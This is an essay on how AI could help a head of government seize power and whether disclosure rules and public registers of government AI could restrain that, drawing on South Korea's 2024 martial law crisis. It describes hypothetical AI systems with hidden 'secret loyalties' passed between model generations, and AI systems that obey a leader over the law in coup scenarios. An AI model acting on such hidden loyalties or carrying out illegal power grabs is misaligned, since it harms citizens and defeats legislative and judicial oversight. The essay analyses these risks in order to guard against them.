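# Transparency requirements as a check on AI-assisted executive power grabs

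## How AI could free an executive from its checks

An executive power grab is an attempt by a head of government or senior officials to gain or keep power beyond the law. One form is the self-coup, in which a sitting leader suddenly seizes power that the law does not give, for example by sending soldiers to shut the legislature. Another is democratic backsliding, in which an elected government gradually weakens elections, courts, the press or the legislature, sometimes over many years. Backsliding is harder to spot because each step may be lawful or nearly so, and it can end in a self-coup once few people remain who could stop one.

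*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) reports more than 200 successful coups worldwide between 1950 and 2010, but 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* says coups almost never happen in mature democracies. One reason is that no leader can carry out a power grab alone. Soldiers have to hold buildings, police have to make arrests and officials have to process orders, and any of them can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist.

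Artificial intelligence (AI) could do much of this work in their place. One proposed safeguard is to make governments and AI developers disclose which AI systems the government uses and how. Whether disclosure would help depends on how AI would loosen the limits on a leader. A failed self-coup shows how those limits work.

### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in a televised address at 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024. The decree banned the activities of the National Assembly, where the opposition held a majority. The constitution lets the Assembly demand an end to martial law, so Yoon had to prevent a vote. The Constitutional Court later found that he sent soldiers and police to the building and told the army to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside" before enough members had gathered (Korea Pro, *Full text*, 2025, unofficial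 translation of the ruling). At about 1 a.m., 190 of the 300 members voted to lift martial law, with none against. Yoon withdrew it before dawn.

Officers and soldiers had slowed the operation at several points. A colonel in the Capital Defense Command refused three times to let helicopters carrying special forces into Seoul's airspace, because the mission had no clear objective. According to The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025), this delayed them by more than 40 minutes, about a quarter of the time between the declaration and the vote. A brigade commander held back live ammunition and told the troops to avoid civilians. Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the special forces, had sent troops to parliament on the defence minister's orders but refused a further order to drag members out, which he judged "clearly illegal", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order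 to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024). Other soldiers had orders to secure the National Election Commission's servers. The Korea Times (2024) reported that they went to a convenience store and ate instant noodles, and the Assembly voted in the meantime.

Conscience was only part of the explanation. The Court held that the vote was possible only because of public resistance and the "passive execution of duties" by soldiers and police. Bad planning also played a part. A retired general said field commanders had broad instructions to occupy the Assembly but no rules of engagement. One celebrated case of refusal is now in dispute. Colonel Cho Seong-hyun testified to telling units to wait short of a bridge instead of going in to remove lawmakers, and the defence ministry decorated Cho for it, Herald Business reported. In August 2026 special prosecutors indicted Cho for taking part in the insurrection.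 They deny that this conduct amounted to refusal, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*, although an earlier special prosecutor had examined the same conduct and brought no charge.

The motives hardly matter for the argument about AI, because confusion, caution and principle all produced delay, which gave the Assembly time to vote. Kim Yong-hyun, the defence minister, had identified the weak point three months earlier, when he brushed aside talk of martial law at a parliamentary hearing by asking whether the military would follow such an order.

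Human reluctance does not always stop an executive from seizing power. Won (2025) recounts in *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon for Abusing* that earlier South Korean presidents used martial law to entrench themselves in 1952, in the 1970s and in 1980, and that the public could do little but endure it. By contrast, a court gave Yoon a life sentence for insurrection in February 2026, and the ruling on the appeal is due on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026).

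### Loyal machines and unequal access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider what happens once a leader no longer needs such people, and describe three risk factors: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

Singular loyalty is an AI system's obedience to one leader or small group above the law or the institution. It can arise without anyone plotting it. In one scenario from Forethought, an army under pressure from a rival power buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots follow presidential orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots will sometimes carry out an illegal order. In a civilian version, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI systems that put presidential directives first and run only minimal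 legal checks. Officials resign and the press objects, but the courts allow it.

Even careful designers would have trouble deciding which orders a military AI system should refuse. Leaders have real authority, and in a constitutional crisis the president, the legislature and the courts may disagree about what the law is. A system that refused every doubtful order would be of little use to an army, but if it accepted any plausible legal justification, a leader could misuse it by having a good lawyer or an AI system draft one.

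A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, deliberately built into an AI system, to serve someone other than the person or body whose instructions it is supposed to follow. Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI company is the most likely to install one, though a government official or a foreign power could also do so. They worry that if developers use one generation of AI to build the next, a single compromised generation can pass the loyalty on, and it may reach the army years after anyone could easily have found it. As of April 2025, researchers had built demonstration models that concealed their aims, but the deception was crude and easy to discover.

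Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. A head of state could demand it on grounds of national security, and would then have better strategic, legal and technical advice than any opponent. In Forethought's scenario for an executive, backsliding turns into a self-coup. A leader puts all advanced AI development under one government agency and keeps the best systems for personal use. The leader's party wins landslides with finely targeted messages. The government sues selected opponents, then stages a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. The leader dissolves the legislature only at the end, when hardly anyone can still object.

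These dangers reinforce each other. An AI adviser available only to the executive could work out how to get loyal systems into the army and test whether they would go along with a coup. For a head of government, though, singular loyalty looks like the most direct route, because a president can ask for it openly. The president can appeal to the principle that the armed forces must obey the commander-in-chief, which is ordinary and, in most circumstances, correct.

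### Five mechanisms of presidential power

A leader can also gain a great deal of power from AI without robot soldiers. Rozenshtein's lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) describes five ways AI could concentrate power in the American presidency.

American courts usually defer to a president who declares an emergency, and emergency powers stayed limited because emergencies ended. That limit had already weakened by October 2025, when more than 40 national emergencies were in force and President Trump had used emergency legislation to impose tariffs over trade imbalances. Rozenshtein expects adversaries with AI to keep the country under constant threat. If a foreign government attacked the power grid, for example, the president could order AI monitoring of network traffic and automated screening of payments within hours. The attack might end within 48 hours while the monitoring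 continued.

The next mechanism is near-total enforcement. Legislatures write harsh penalties expecting that police and prosecutors will lack the staff to pursue most minor breaches. Rozenshtein imagines a president who orders one AI system to find every person who has overstayed a visa and to issue the enforcement orders automatically. This would make the law far more severe than its drafters intended. It is less obvious that this would help a power grab, since full enforcement would also affect the president's supporters. Selective enforcement is the greater danger. Forethought argues that cheap AI labour would let a leader pursue opponents under laws that governments had never had the staff to enforce.

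Mass government messaging needs even less legal change, because the First Amendment does not restrict the American government's own speech. Rozenshtein gives a real example from China. Documents leaked in August 2025 described a system from the company GoLaxy that monitors millions of posts a day and writes personalised replies. By Rozenshtein's account, the Chinese government used it against Hong Kong's protest movement and to influence elections in Taiwan. An American president in the middle of a scandal could send every household a version of events tailored to it and drown out a congressional investigation with the volume of messages.

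Hardly anyone can see how national security AI works or how it is used. The law professor Ashley Deeks calls it a "double black box" because the AI is hard to explain and the government uses it in secret. Rozenshtein illustrates the problem with an imagined cyberattack at 3:47 a.m. An American military system detects the intrusion in 30 milliseconds, chooses a counterattack in less than a second and has disrupted the foreign military's networks three minutes later. An officer learns of it at 3:51, the president over breakfast, and the leaders of Congress from CNN. This is a slightly odd example of presidential power, since the president had no part in the decision either, but it shows how little time anybody has to object.

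The other mechanisms depend on central control of the bureaucracy. The federal government has nearly three million employees, and no president can know what they are all doing. In early 2025 the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) emailed federal workers and asked them to list what they had accomplished that week. According to Rozenshtein's lecture, DOGE used AI to assess whether the work they described was mission critical. It had already used Llama 2, an AI model from Meta, to classify replies to an earlier email offering staff deferred resignation. Rozenshtein was more cautious in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a later conversation with Goldsmith, where he relied on press reports and did not know how far the effort had gone.

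The next step would be a model that learns the president's preferences from speeches, orders and posts, and that officials must consult before they decide anything. The two law professors call this an oracle. White House staff would occasionally show the president a sample of its answers and correct the model. Its answers would then serve as the president's opinion even on matters the president had never thought about, such as wetland permits and organic labels.

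### What officials do that AI systems would not

The oracle leaves officials in their jobs. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) predicts four losses if AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, take over the officials' work.

If AI agents replaced civil servants, an executive would face fewer refusals of unlawful orders. Civil servants have reasons to resist such orders: the law protects employees who refuse to break it, a later administration may prosecute those who comply, and most people have limits on what they will do. An AI agent has no career and no fear of prison. O'Keefe and colleagues assume that its makers will optimise it for obedience unless the law requires otherwise.

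Fewer scandals would come to light. Congress and the public have learned of many abuses only because an employee spoke up, and government AI systems will have instructions to keep secrets. Officials who understand this may give their most controversial work to AI.

Courts would have less time to act. A judge can halt a deportation or a seizure of property that takes weeks to organise. If AI agents finish the job in an afternoon, the injured person can only sue afterwards. Damages from the federal government are hard to win, and in some cases money would not repair the harm.

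AI would also make actions harder to attribute to the government. People can generally find out whether a person works for the government, but when software breaks into a rival politician's accounts, investigators may never connect it with the office that gave the instruction.

Seoul gives a rough measure of the first and third of these, refusal and time. If software instructed to approve military flights had controlled the airspace, the special forces would have reached the Assembly more than 40 minutes sooner. That might not have been enough, because the crowd and Kwak would still have been there.

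All four losses are predictions about how government AI would work by default. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether engineers could build government AI that obeys court orders automatically or reports abuses to Congress. A government could buy such systems, but a leader bent on a power grab has strong reason to buy ones without these safeguards.

### What exists in late 2026

The arguments rest on different assumptions about the technology. Rozenshtein's five mechanisms do not depend on speculative technology. By October 2025, the Pentagon's video analysis programme, Project Maven, let 20 people do work that had taken 2,000, and FBI algorithms ranked thousands of tips a day by urgency and credibility. Rozenshtein expected AI to build large software projects and produce advanced mathematical proofs by 2030 at the latest, and it already does both. In the December 2025 conversation with Goldsmith,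 Rozenshtein described agents that could work for five to fifteen minutes at a stretch. A year later, the best agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Slow adoption now limits governments' use of AI for office work at least as much as the technology's abilities do. In May 2026 O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that AI had yet to transform how the executive branch functions, whether because of technical limits, bureaucratic inertia or something else. Goldsmith doubted that the American government had the competence to build a presidential oracle within three to five years. Rozenshtein largely conceded this for a complete oracle, but argued that a model that scores every asylum application as strictly or leniently as the president prefers would be easy to build now. He added that for anyone who studies the presidency, an executive with ten per cent more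 power is a very big change.

Forethought's coup scenarios assume much more capable AI, which surpasses the best human experts in strategy, persuasion, weapons development and cyber offence. The military versions mostly also assume robots and drones that replace soldiers entirely. AI has moved closer to these capabilities since April 2025, most clearly in software and hacking. An army without soldiers remains an assumption about the future, as does a secret loyalty in an AI system that survives years of testing by people who are looking for it. Exclusive access already exists in part, because developers use their strongest models in-house before anyone else can. But several companies compete to build the best models, and 80,000 Hours counts strong competition among the forces that could keep power spread out.

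The near-term danger is therefore mainly backsliding through surveillance, selective enforcement, propaganda and a more obedient civil service. A self-coup that needs no human help could come later, but nobody can predict when with much confidence.

### The democratic case for presidential control

Some people don't see a more obedient civil service as a danger. Goldsmith told Rozenshtein, "The president's elected; the bureaucracy isn't." Voters choose a president to carry out a programme, and career officials can slow down lawful programmes as well as unlawful ones by misreading instructions, leaving files untouched or waiting for the next election. Harry Truman predicted that Eisenhower, a general, would give orders from the Oval Office and find that nothing happened. On this view, an AI system that faithfully applies the president's policy in every field office gives voters more influence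 over what the government does.

The Supreme Court has reasoned similarly, stressing that only the president and vice president are elected by the entire nation. It has also moved towards the theory of the unitary executive, which holds that all executive power belongs to the president personally. Automated decisions might also be fairer, since a system that treats identical cases identically would not make the outcome depend on whether a person gets a kind official or a harsh one. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that AI could make government more efficient and democratically responsive, and they do not present any human bureaucracy as a model.

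Rozenshtein answers that the friction may be "a feature, not a bug". On this view, the balance between president, Congress and a partly independent civil service expresses the will of the people, and one election every four years is a poor substitute. Rozenshtein also suggests that partisans imagine the same tool in the hands of the other side. Goldsmith asks why anyone should speak of dictatorship if the president is elected and the AI obeys the law. Rozenshtein replies that this argument relies heavily on the AI being "constrained by law". Engineers do not yet know how to make an AI system follow the law reliably, and Congress may lack the power or the will to insist on it.

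Goldsmith's condition is the central issue. Friction does not reliably separate lawful orders from unlawful ones, since a civil servant who stalls an unlawful order in one administration may stall a lawful one in the next. If AI systems could be relied on to refuse illegal orders and no others, most of the case for friction would disappear, though the worry about wild policy swings between administrations would remain. But citizens, judges and legislators would have to know that the condition held, which would require knowing what instructions the systems had, whose orders took priority and what the systems had done. The democratic argument depends on this information as much as Rozenshtein's does, because voters cannot hold a president to account for decisions they never hear of.

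### What a transparency requirement is

A transparency requirement is a binding duty to disclose specified information about AI to the public or to a named body, such as a legislative committee, a court or an inspector general (an official who investigates a government agency from within). The duty may fall on the agency that uses an AI system or on the company that developed it. The information may concern which systems the government has, what they can do, whom they are meant to obey and how officials use them. Voluntary disclosure does not count as a transparency requirement, however much a government publishes. A president could comply in full and still deploy a system with singular loyalty, because the duty to disclose does not itself ban anything. It would then be up to the recipients of the information to object while they still had the power to do so.

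## How disclosure can restrain an executive

Information about a government's AI can restrain a leader only once it reaches someone who can intervene, such as a judge who can issue an injunction or a legislature that can cut off funding. Getting it there takes several steps, and the leader can escape scrutiny if any one of them fails.

### From a record to a response

Suppose a tax authority uses an AI system to choose whom to investigate, and an aide to the president tells the agency to move opposition donors up the list. Stopping that instruction would take five steps.

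Someone, or some software, must record the change. If the aide telephones an engineer who alters the settings without leaving a log, there is nothing to disclose. The agency must then give the record to a person outside the president's chain of command. That person must verify it, because the agency could hand over an old copy of the instructions while the system runs on new ones. Someone independent must also understand what the record means. The settings might give extra weight to people who support certain charities without ever mentioning donors, which looks harmless until an analyst finds out who those people are. Finally, someone with the power to stop the practice must do so.

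As a hypothetical example, if each of the five steps has a 0.9 chance of succeeding once the earlier steps have succeeded, the whole chain works with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If the chance for any one step drops to 0.2, the total falls to about 0.13. Perfecting the other four steps would then raise the total only to 0.2, while improving the weak step from 0.2 to 0.4 would double it to about 0.26. A law that requires more detailed publication therefore achieves little if the courts are too weak to act on what they read.

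The probabilities also depend on the leader, who can attack the weakest step, for example by dismissing the inspector who verifies the records, so figures from ordinary times will be too optimistic. A second route to the same information helps somewhat. If a journalist's source offers another chain that works with probability 0.13, and the two chains are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 0.25. They are unlikely to be fully independent, though, since both may end at the same court.

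*Transparency and Corruption* (Lindstedt and Naurin, 2005) distinguishes three successive stages. Transparency means that people can get hold of information, publicity means that a broad audience has taken it in, and accountability requires that somebody impose a penalty. Many public documents never get past the first stage because they interest few people, the press doesn't pick them up, or more trivial material buries them.

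### What to disclose and to whom

Forethought recommends that AI developers share five kinds of information.

| What the developer discloses | What recipients could learn |
|---|---|
| Capabilities: what its models can do in AI research, weapons development, hacking, strategy and persuasion, including models that only its own staff use | Whether anyone has abilities that would help in a power grab |
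| Uses: who runs AI systems, for what purpose and with how much computing power | Whether someone is running an illegitimate project |
| Model specifications: how the models should behave and whose instructions take priority, with evidence of how well they comply | Whether a leader's orders outrank the law |
| Safeguards: the measures meant to stop models from helping with a coup | Where the protection is weak |
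| Risk assessments: the developer's own analysis of how likely an AI-enabled coup is | Whether the developer takes the danger seriously |

These disclosures reveal different problems. In the tax example, a record of uses might reveal the problem, but a list of capabilities would not. A model specification could expose a system with singular loyalty if the document ranks the president above the courts. It would not expose a secret loyalty, because whoever installed one would leave it out. Finding it would take auditors with access to the model and its training data. Forethought also addresses its list mainly to developers, but a developer may know little about what an agency does with its product, so a duty to report uses would have to bind the agency as well.

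If the only aim were to prevent power grabs, Forethought would make all of this public. But some of it could help foreign enemies or criminals, or reveal commercial secrets, so Forethought proposes tiered disclosure for that material. The full version would go to a significant number of the developer's employees, officials in the executive, legislators from every major party, and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes and independent auditors. Where possible, academics, allied countries, civil society groups and journalists would also receive information. The public would get a redacted version.

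Some of these recipients can restrain a head of government much better than others. Officials in the executive can restrain a company's chief executive, but they work for the president. The requirement to include every major party matters more here, because legislators from the president's own party may prefer to keep quiet. Redaction can also weaken disclosure, since the organisation with something to hide decides what to redact. Forethought proposes giving independent auditors enough access to check that the information is accurate and the redactions are appropriate.

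A legislator who learns of an abuse but has no authority over it cannot stop it. Forethought therefore recommends shared decision-making alongside transparency, for instance through contracts that give the company and the government each a veto over especially dangerous deployments. It also suggests configuring AI systems to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup, so that disclosure would not depend on the agency.

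### How high the risk of failure must be

Disclosure can stop an attempted power grab that is under way, or deter a leader from trying one. A short calculation shows what deterrence requires.

Let G be what the leader gains from a successful power grab and L what the leader loses from a failed one, both compared with not trying at all. Let p be the chance that someone stops the attempt. The leader's expected payoff is (1 − p)G − pL. This is negative when pL is greater than (1 − p)G, and rearranging gives the condition for deterrence:

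p > G/(G + L)

If the leader sees the gain from success and the loss from failure as equal, the threshold is 0.5, so the healthy chain in the example, at 0.59, would deter the leader, but the broken one, at 0.13, would not. If the gain is four times the loss, the threshold rises to 0.8 and neither chain would deter the leader. If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold falls to 0.1 and both chains would.

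Lindstedt and Naurin use a similar rule for bribery, in which an official takes a bribe if the benefit exceeds the probability of being held to account multiplied by the cost. However, a corrupt official may enjoy the money before anyone finds out, while a leader who fails to seize power never gets the prize. The two rules are the same if the cost of failure includes the lost prize, so that it equals G + L.

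Deterrence depends on the leader's own estimate of p, which may be wrong. South Korea's checks defeated President Yoon's self-coup but had not deterred it. L also varies. A president who expects to go to prison after leaving office loses little more by trying to stay, so the threshold moves towards 1.

Democratic backsliding is harder to deter than a self-coup for the same reason. When a court strikes down one small abuse, the leader can usually drop it and try another, so the loss L is close to zero. If the loss were one tenth of the gain, the chance of being stopped would have to exceed 0.91 to deter the leader. Disclosure works better against small steps if a penalty follows, or if opponents treat each step as part of a larger attempt and respond to the whole.

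The formula assumes a leader who is already considering a power grab. Forethought argues that some leaders might consider one only if they saw a clear opportunity, so safeguards could keep the idea from occurring to them. It also acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards first. But a leader who repealed a disclosure law to hide something would have to do so publicly.

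### Disclosure in time

A high probability of discovery is little use if discovery comes too late. For any power grab there is a point of no return, after which opponents can no longer reverse it by lawful means. Disclosure has to come before that point by more than the time opponents need to respond. If D is the moment of disclosure, R the response time and N the point of no return, the condition is:

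D + R < N

In Seoul, disclosure was immediate because Yoon announced martial law on television. The National Assembly took about two and a half hours to gather and vote. A vote would have become impossible once soldiers had removed or shut out enough members, and the officers who delayed the helicopters pushed that moment later. An executive who used AI to take control of the tax authority or the police would not need to announce it on television, so disclosure could come much later or never.

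Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agency can switch to a new AI system in two days, a court needs ten days to issue an order, and the legislature needs sixty to pass a law. If the switch is hard to reverse, disclosure on the day of deployment comes too late for either to prevent it. Thirty days' notice would give the court time to act, but not the legislature. R also has to include time for verification and analysis, which could take longer than the court hearing if the only evidence is a large and unfamiliar AI model. Governments can meet the condition by requiring earlier notice, preparing auditors and courts to work faster, or introducing important systems in stages so that N comes later.

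A yearly report would be useless against a sudden self-coup, but it could help against backsliding that lasts five years. In the slower case, nobody knows in advance when the legislature will lose its ability to resist. The loss does not happen on a single day, and members may recognise the point of no return only after they have passed it. They therefore have to respond to early disclosures, when the evidence of bad intent is weakest and the government can most plausibly call them alarmist.

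### Why private briefings are not enough

In a serious crisis, the people who respond to a disclosure usually need each other's support. A judge's order has little force if the police ignore it, and a general who refuses an order may end up in prison if nobody else refuses.

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem of this kind. Limits on a ruler last only when respecting them is in the ruler's interest, and that requires citizens to act together when the ruler oversteps. In the version summarised in *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006), two groups agree to rebel together if the ruler violates the rights of either. The agreement is fragile because the ruler can attack only one group, and the other then has to take risks on its behalf.

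In a simple example, two groups each decide whether to resist a ruler. A group loses 1 unit by resisting, and each group gains 3 units if both resist but nothing if only one does. A group that puts the chance of the other joining at q expects to gain 3q − 1 from resisting, so it should resist only if q is above one third. Their decisions may depend less on how bad the ruler's conduct is than on what each expects the other to do.

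Suppose the leader of the opposition, the chief justice and the head of the army each learn in a separate secret briefing that the government's new AI systems will obey the president even against a court order. All three could be alarmed and still sensibly do nothing, because none of them knows whether the others have heard, and secrecy rules may forbid them to ask. If a newspaper printed the same fact, they would learn nothing new about the AI, but each would know that the others knew. *Information, Democracy, and Autocracy*, by Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland, argues more generally that mass political action depends on shared information, from which people learn what others believe as well as what is true.

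In Fearon's formal model, a ruler divides a fixed sum among a large population and keeps whatever is left. Protest is costly, and the ruler falls only if enough citizens take part. When each citizen sees only his or her own share, and small protests go unnoticed, the only stable outcome is that the ruler keeps everything. Regular elections can change this. If a ruler cancels or blatantly rigs one, everyone sees it at the same time, and it serves as a signal to resist.

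A disclosure requirement with a fixed date could work in the same way as a scheduled election, though more weakly. People don't need to understand AI to see that the government has failed to publish a report due on 1 March. Far fewer people would notice a missing report than a missed election, so the effect depends on journalists and opposition parties drawing attention to it.

Public information makes collective resistance possible but does not guarantee it. Even in the version of Fearon's model where everyone sees everything the ruler does, one stable outcome is that nobody protests because nobody expects anyone else to.

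Tiered disclosure gives up some of this benefit in exchange for secrecy. A joint briefing for legislators of all parties would preserve more of it than separate briefings, since each legislator would know who else had been briefed. They still could not coordinate with voters or soldiers. The redacted public version should therefore keep the facts people could organise around, above all whose orders the AI systems put first, even if it leaves out how the systems work.

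Leaders can sometimes benefit from disclosure. *Why Do Autocrats Disclose?* argues that some autocrats publish economic data because it helps the population mobilise, which also threatens their rivals within the elite. A president might likewise disclose how a disloyal ministry uses AI but not how the presidential office uses it. A rule that applies to every agency makes this harder than one that lets the executive choose which agencies disclose.

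### When being watched makes officials worse

Economists have a different objection, which is that officials sometimes make worse decisions when their actions are watched. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) finds that the public benefits from seeing the consequences of a decision, but that seeing the decision itself can do harm if officials care mainly about looking competent.

Prat's numerical example can be illustrated with security officials who judge whether warnings of an attack are real. Half of the officials are able, and half of the warnings are real. An able official recognises every real attack but guesses when the warning is false. The other officials always guess. If the public sees only whether an official was right, officials do best to follow their own judgement, and they are right five times in eight on average.

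If the public also sees which call the official made, dismissing a real attack becomes much more embarrassing than raising a false alarm, because able officials never dismiss a real attack but can easily raise a false alarm. Every official therefore treats every warning as real, even when they privately think it is false. Officials are then right only half the time, and the public can no longer tell which ones are able.

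Courts and legislatures have long accepted a similar argument. When the US Supreme Court recognised executive privilege in 1974, it reasoned that people who expect publication "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". Prat notes that more than 30 countries with open government codes allowed some secrecy while officials were still deciding. Sweden, which has the oldest such law, gave citizens no right to information about a decision until the government had carried it out.

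Prat's model suggests that governments should disclose decisions only once people can also judge the results. This conflicts with the timing condition. If a decision gives a president control of an automated police force, people may not see the results until it is too late to reverse the decision.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the officials Prat describes want to seem clever, not to break the law. If fear of being watched makes an official act as a law-abiding colleague would, the safeguard is working. Much of what Forethought wants disclosed is also lasting information about a system, such as what it can do and whom it obeys, and publishing this puts little pressure on the officials who later use the system. Records of individual uses are closer to Prat's case, so it is sensible to make and preserve them immediately, let an independent body see them, and publish them after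 a delay.

The broader worry about overcautious officials has some support. DemocracySpot's *Could Corruption Be Good For Your Health?* describes research on a Brazilian anti-corruption programme that reduced procurement manipulation in health spending. But hospital beds and immunisation coverage got worse, and spending fell so far that corruption per dollar spent rose. Procurement officials may have stopped buying supplies because they could no longer profit, or because they feared punishment for honest mistakes. A badly designed AI disclosure rule could similarly discourage officials from using helpful systems while doing little to restrain a president who ignores it.

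### Evidence from corruption and political stability

Researchers have not tested whether AI disclosure prevents power grabs, and such a test would be very difficult because power grabs are rare. They have studied transparency in general, mostly by comparing countries.

Lindstedt and Naurin compared more than 100 countries, using press freedom as a proxy for transparency and surveys of perceived corruption to measure corruption. After allowing for national income and the rule of law, they found that countries with a freer press had less corruption on average. But press freedom had no clear effect in countries without free elections. The effect grew stronger as elections became freer, and Lindstedt and Naurin could be reasonably confident only that press freedom reduced corruption where electoral democracy scored above 6 on a scale from 0 to 10.

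Education mattered at least as much. In countries with very little schooling, press freedom had no reliable effect even when elections were fully free. At the highest level of education, a free press was associated with less corruption even under authoritarian rule. Lindstedt and Naurin infer from this that a public able to absorb information matters more than the formal means of punishing officials. They also found that elections without a free press were associated with more corruption, so neither safeguard was very effective alone. In the 2010 journal version, they also distinguished between information that officials release themselves and information that outsiders such as journalists obtain, and found that what officials release is less effective.

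These comparisons cover roughly one moment, and perceived corruption may differ from actual corruption. A later re-test, *Reexamining the Relationship Between Press Freedom and Corruption*, also found that the effect of a free press varied with how established a country's democracy was.

Experimental results are less encouraging. The Living Library summarises two randomised controlled trials in which transparency significantly affected almost none of the quantitative measures. Interviews and other qualitative evidence suggested that some limited oversight followed when the interventions did expose corruption. Yet Schnell (2023), in *To Know Is To Act?*, reviewed research from several disciplines and found that citizens do react to information about corruption, even in countries with weak institutions. Schnell also cites a 2021 meta-analysis, which statistically pooled earlier studies and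 confirmed a link between transparency and lower corruption, but says that little is known about how and when transparency works. Transparency probably helps on average, but in many cases it has no effect.

The evidence on political stability is closer to the subject of power grabs. Hollyer and colleagues measured transparency by whether the governments of 125 countries supplied 240 types of economic data to the World Bank from 1980 to 2010. *Transparency, Protest and Democratic Stability* (Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland, 2018) found that more transparent democracies were less likely to collapse or to have leaders lose office by irregular means. Hollyer and colleagues argue that better-informed voters can remove bad leaders at elections and so have less reason to give up on the system.

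Autocracies showed the reverse. A one standard deviation increase in openness was associated with a 40 to 50 per cent higher risk that a regime would fall to a popular revolt or become a democracy, though the estimates were imprecise and some were not statistically significant by the usual standard. Strikes and demonstrations were more common in open autocracies, but assassinations and guerrilla movements were not, and coups were less likely. This pattern fits the coordination argument, since strikes and demonstrations are the forms of opposition that depend on many people trusting one another to turn up. The three researchers caution that these are correlations and may partly reflect other differences between regimes.

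The lower risk of democratic collapse is the result most relevant to executive power grabs. But the index measures the publication of economic data such as growth figures, which have little in common with the instructions given to a police AI system.

### What carries over to government AI

The findings on elections and education apply best to AI disclosure, because they concern the later steps of the chain, which are much the same whatever the information is about. An AI disclosure rule should restrain an executive most where courts, elections and the press are already strong. A country should therefore adopt one before backsliding is far advanced, while courts, voters and journalists can still act on the information.

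For AI, the nearest equivalent of a well-educated public is probably a small group of independent experts. Few voters will read a model specification, but they do not need to if auditors they trust can tell them that it puts the president above the law. The cross-country studies did not test this analogy.

Disclosure is also both more necessary and less reliable when AI is involved. People know when an official has demanded a bribe or when they have lost a job, and the citizens in Fearon's model at least know how much they have received. But someone under tax investigation may not know that an AI system chose them, let alone why. A journalist can find a bribed official's new house without the government's help, but an AI system's settings are stored on computers that the agency or its supplier controls. Most AI disclosure therefore relies on the people under scrutiny to release the information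 themselves, which Lindstedt and Naurin found less effective. Auditors with direct access to the systems could do some of the work that investigative reporters do on corruption.

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, doubts that any arrangement of this sort can succeed. Governments buy AI for surveillance and security, often to use on their own citizens, and are reluctant to publish how it performs. Trade secrecy laws also protect the suppliers. More fundamentally, Veitch argues that autonomous AI makes decisions that existing law cannot classify as legal or illegal, because the system is not a legal person and cannot be meaningfully punished. If so, the last step of the chain would fail no matter how good the disclosure was.

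This goes too far for the cases that matter most here. An AI system cannot stand trial, but the law can reach the people who bought it, decided whose orders it would follow and gave it a task. Veitch's argument is stronger where a system produces an abuse that no official clearly requested. To hold anyone responsible in such a case, a court would need to know who chose the system, what tests they had seen and whether they kept using it after the first complaints.

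## Public registers of government AI

A public register lists the AI systems a government uses, with a few facts about each. Several democracies keep one, so registers offer the best evidence so far of what happens when an executive has to disclose the AI it uses. Most of that evidence comes from the American AI use case inventory, which federal agencies must compile and, with exceptions, publish each year.

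### What American law requires

President Trump created the inventory in December 2020 with Executive Order 13960, and Congress wrote it into law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the president's office that supervises federal agencies, writes the detailed rules. Its memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 sets the safeguards for the riskiest uses.

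Under the relevant section of the Act, printed as a note in Title 40 of the U.S. Code, OMB's director must require the head of each agency to keep an inventory of current and planned AI uses, share it with other agencies and make it public. Agencies publish their inventories "in a manner determined by the Director", as far as practicable and subject to laws and policies that protect privacy, law enforcement and national security. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The section sets no penalty for omissions and does not assign anyone to check the inventories.

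The duty also expires in about February 2028, roughly nine months before the next presidential election, because OMB had to impose it within 60 days of 23 December 2022 and maintain it for five years. Unless Congress extends it, the inventory would then rest on the executive order and the memorandum, and a president can have both withdrawn without anyone else's approval.

Until then a president cannot lawfully abolish the inventory, but could make it much less useful. The section on inventories does not mention high-impact AI, testing or appeals, and the Act never defines a "use case". All of that came from OMB, whose director works for the president. Government lawyers could also cite the words "to the extent practicable" if the president wanted to publish less.

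### How a use gets onto the list

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* leaves nearly every decision to the agency that uses the AI.

The agency first decides whether it has anything to report. OMB defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to advance its mission, improve decisions or benefit the public. Planned, pilot and operating systems all count, as do systems retired since the agency's last report. Basic and applied research counts only if it aims to produce a tool for the agency or already influences decisions about people. AI inside a national security system is excluded. When in doubt, agencies should include the use.

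An agency cannot report AI it does not know it has. The FBI told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that suppliers may build AI into their products and buyers cannot verify this without technical details they seldom get.

OMB lets an agency report 20 common commercial uses of AI collectively, by certifying on a form that it has them. They include transcribing meetings, sorting incoming email, summarising long reports, writing first drafts, generating code and scheduling social media posts. This sensibly spares readers thousands of entries about meeting notes, but a leader could use these same tools to influence what officials read and write. If the White House gave an agency a drafting assistant that had political instructions built in, the public inventory might show only that the agency drafts documents with AI.

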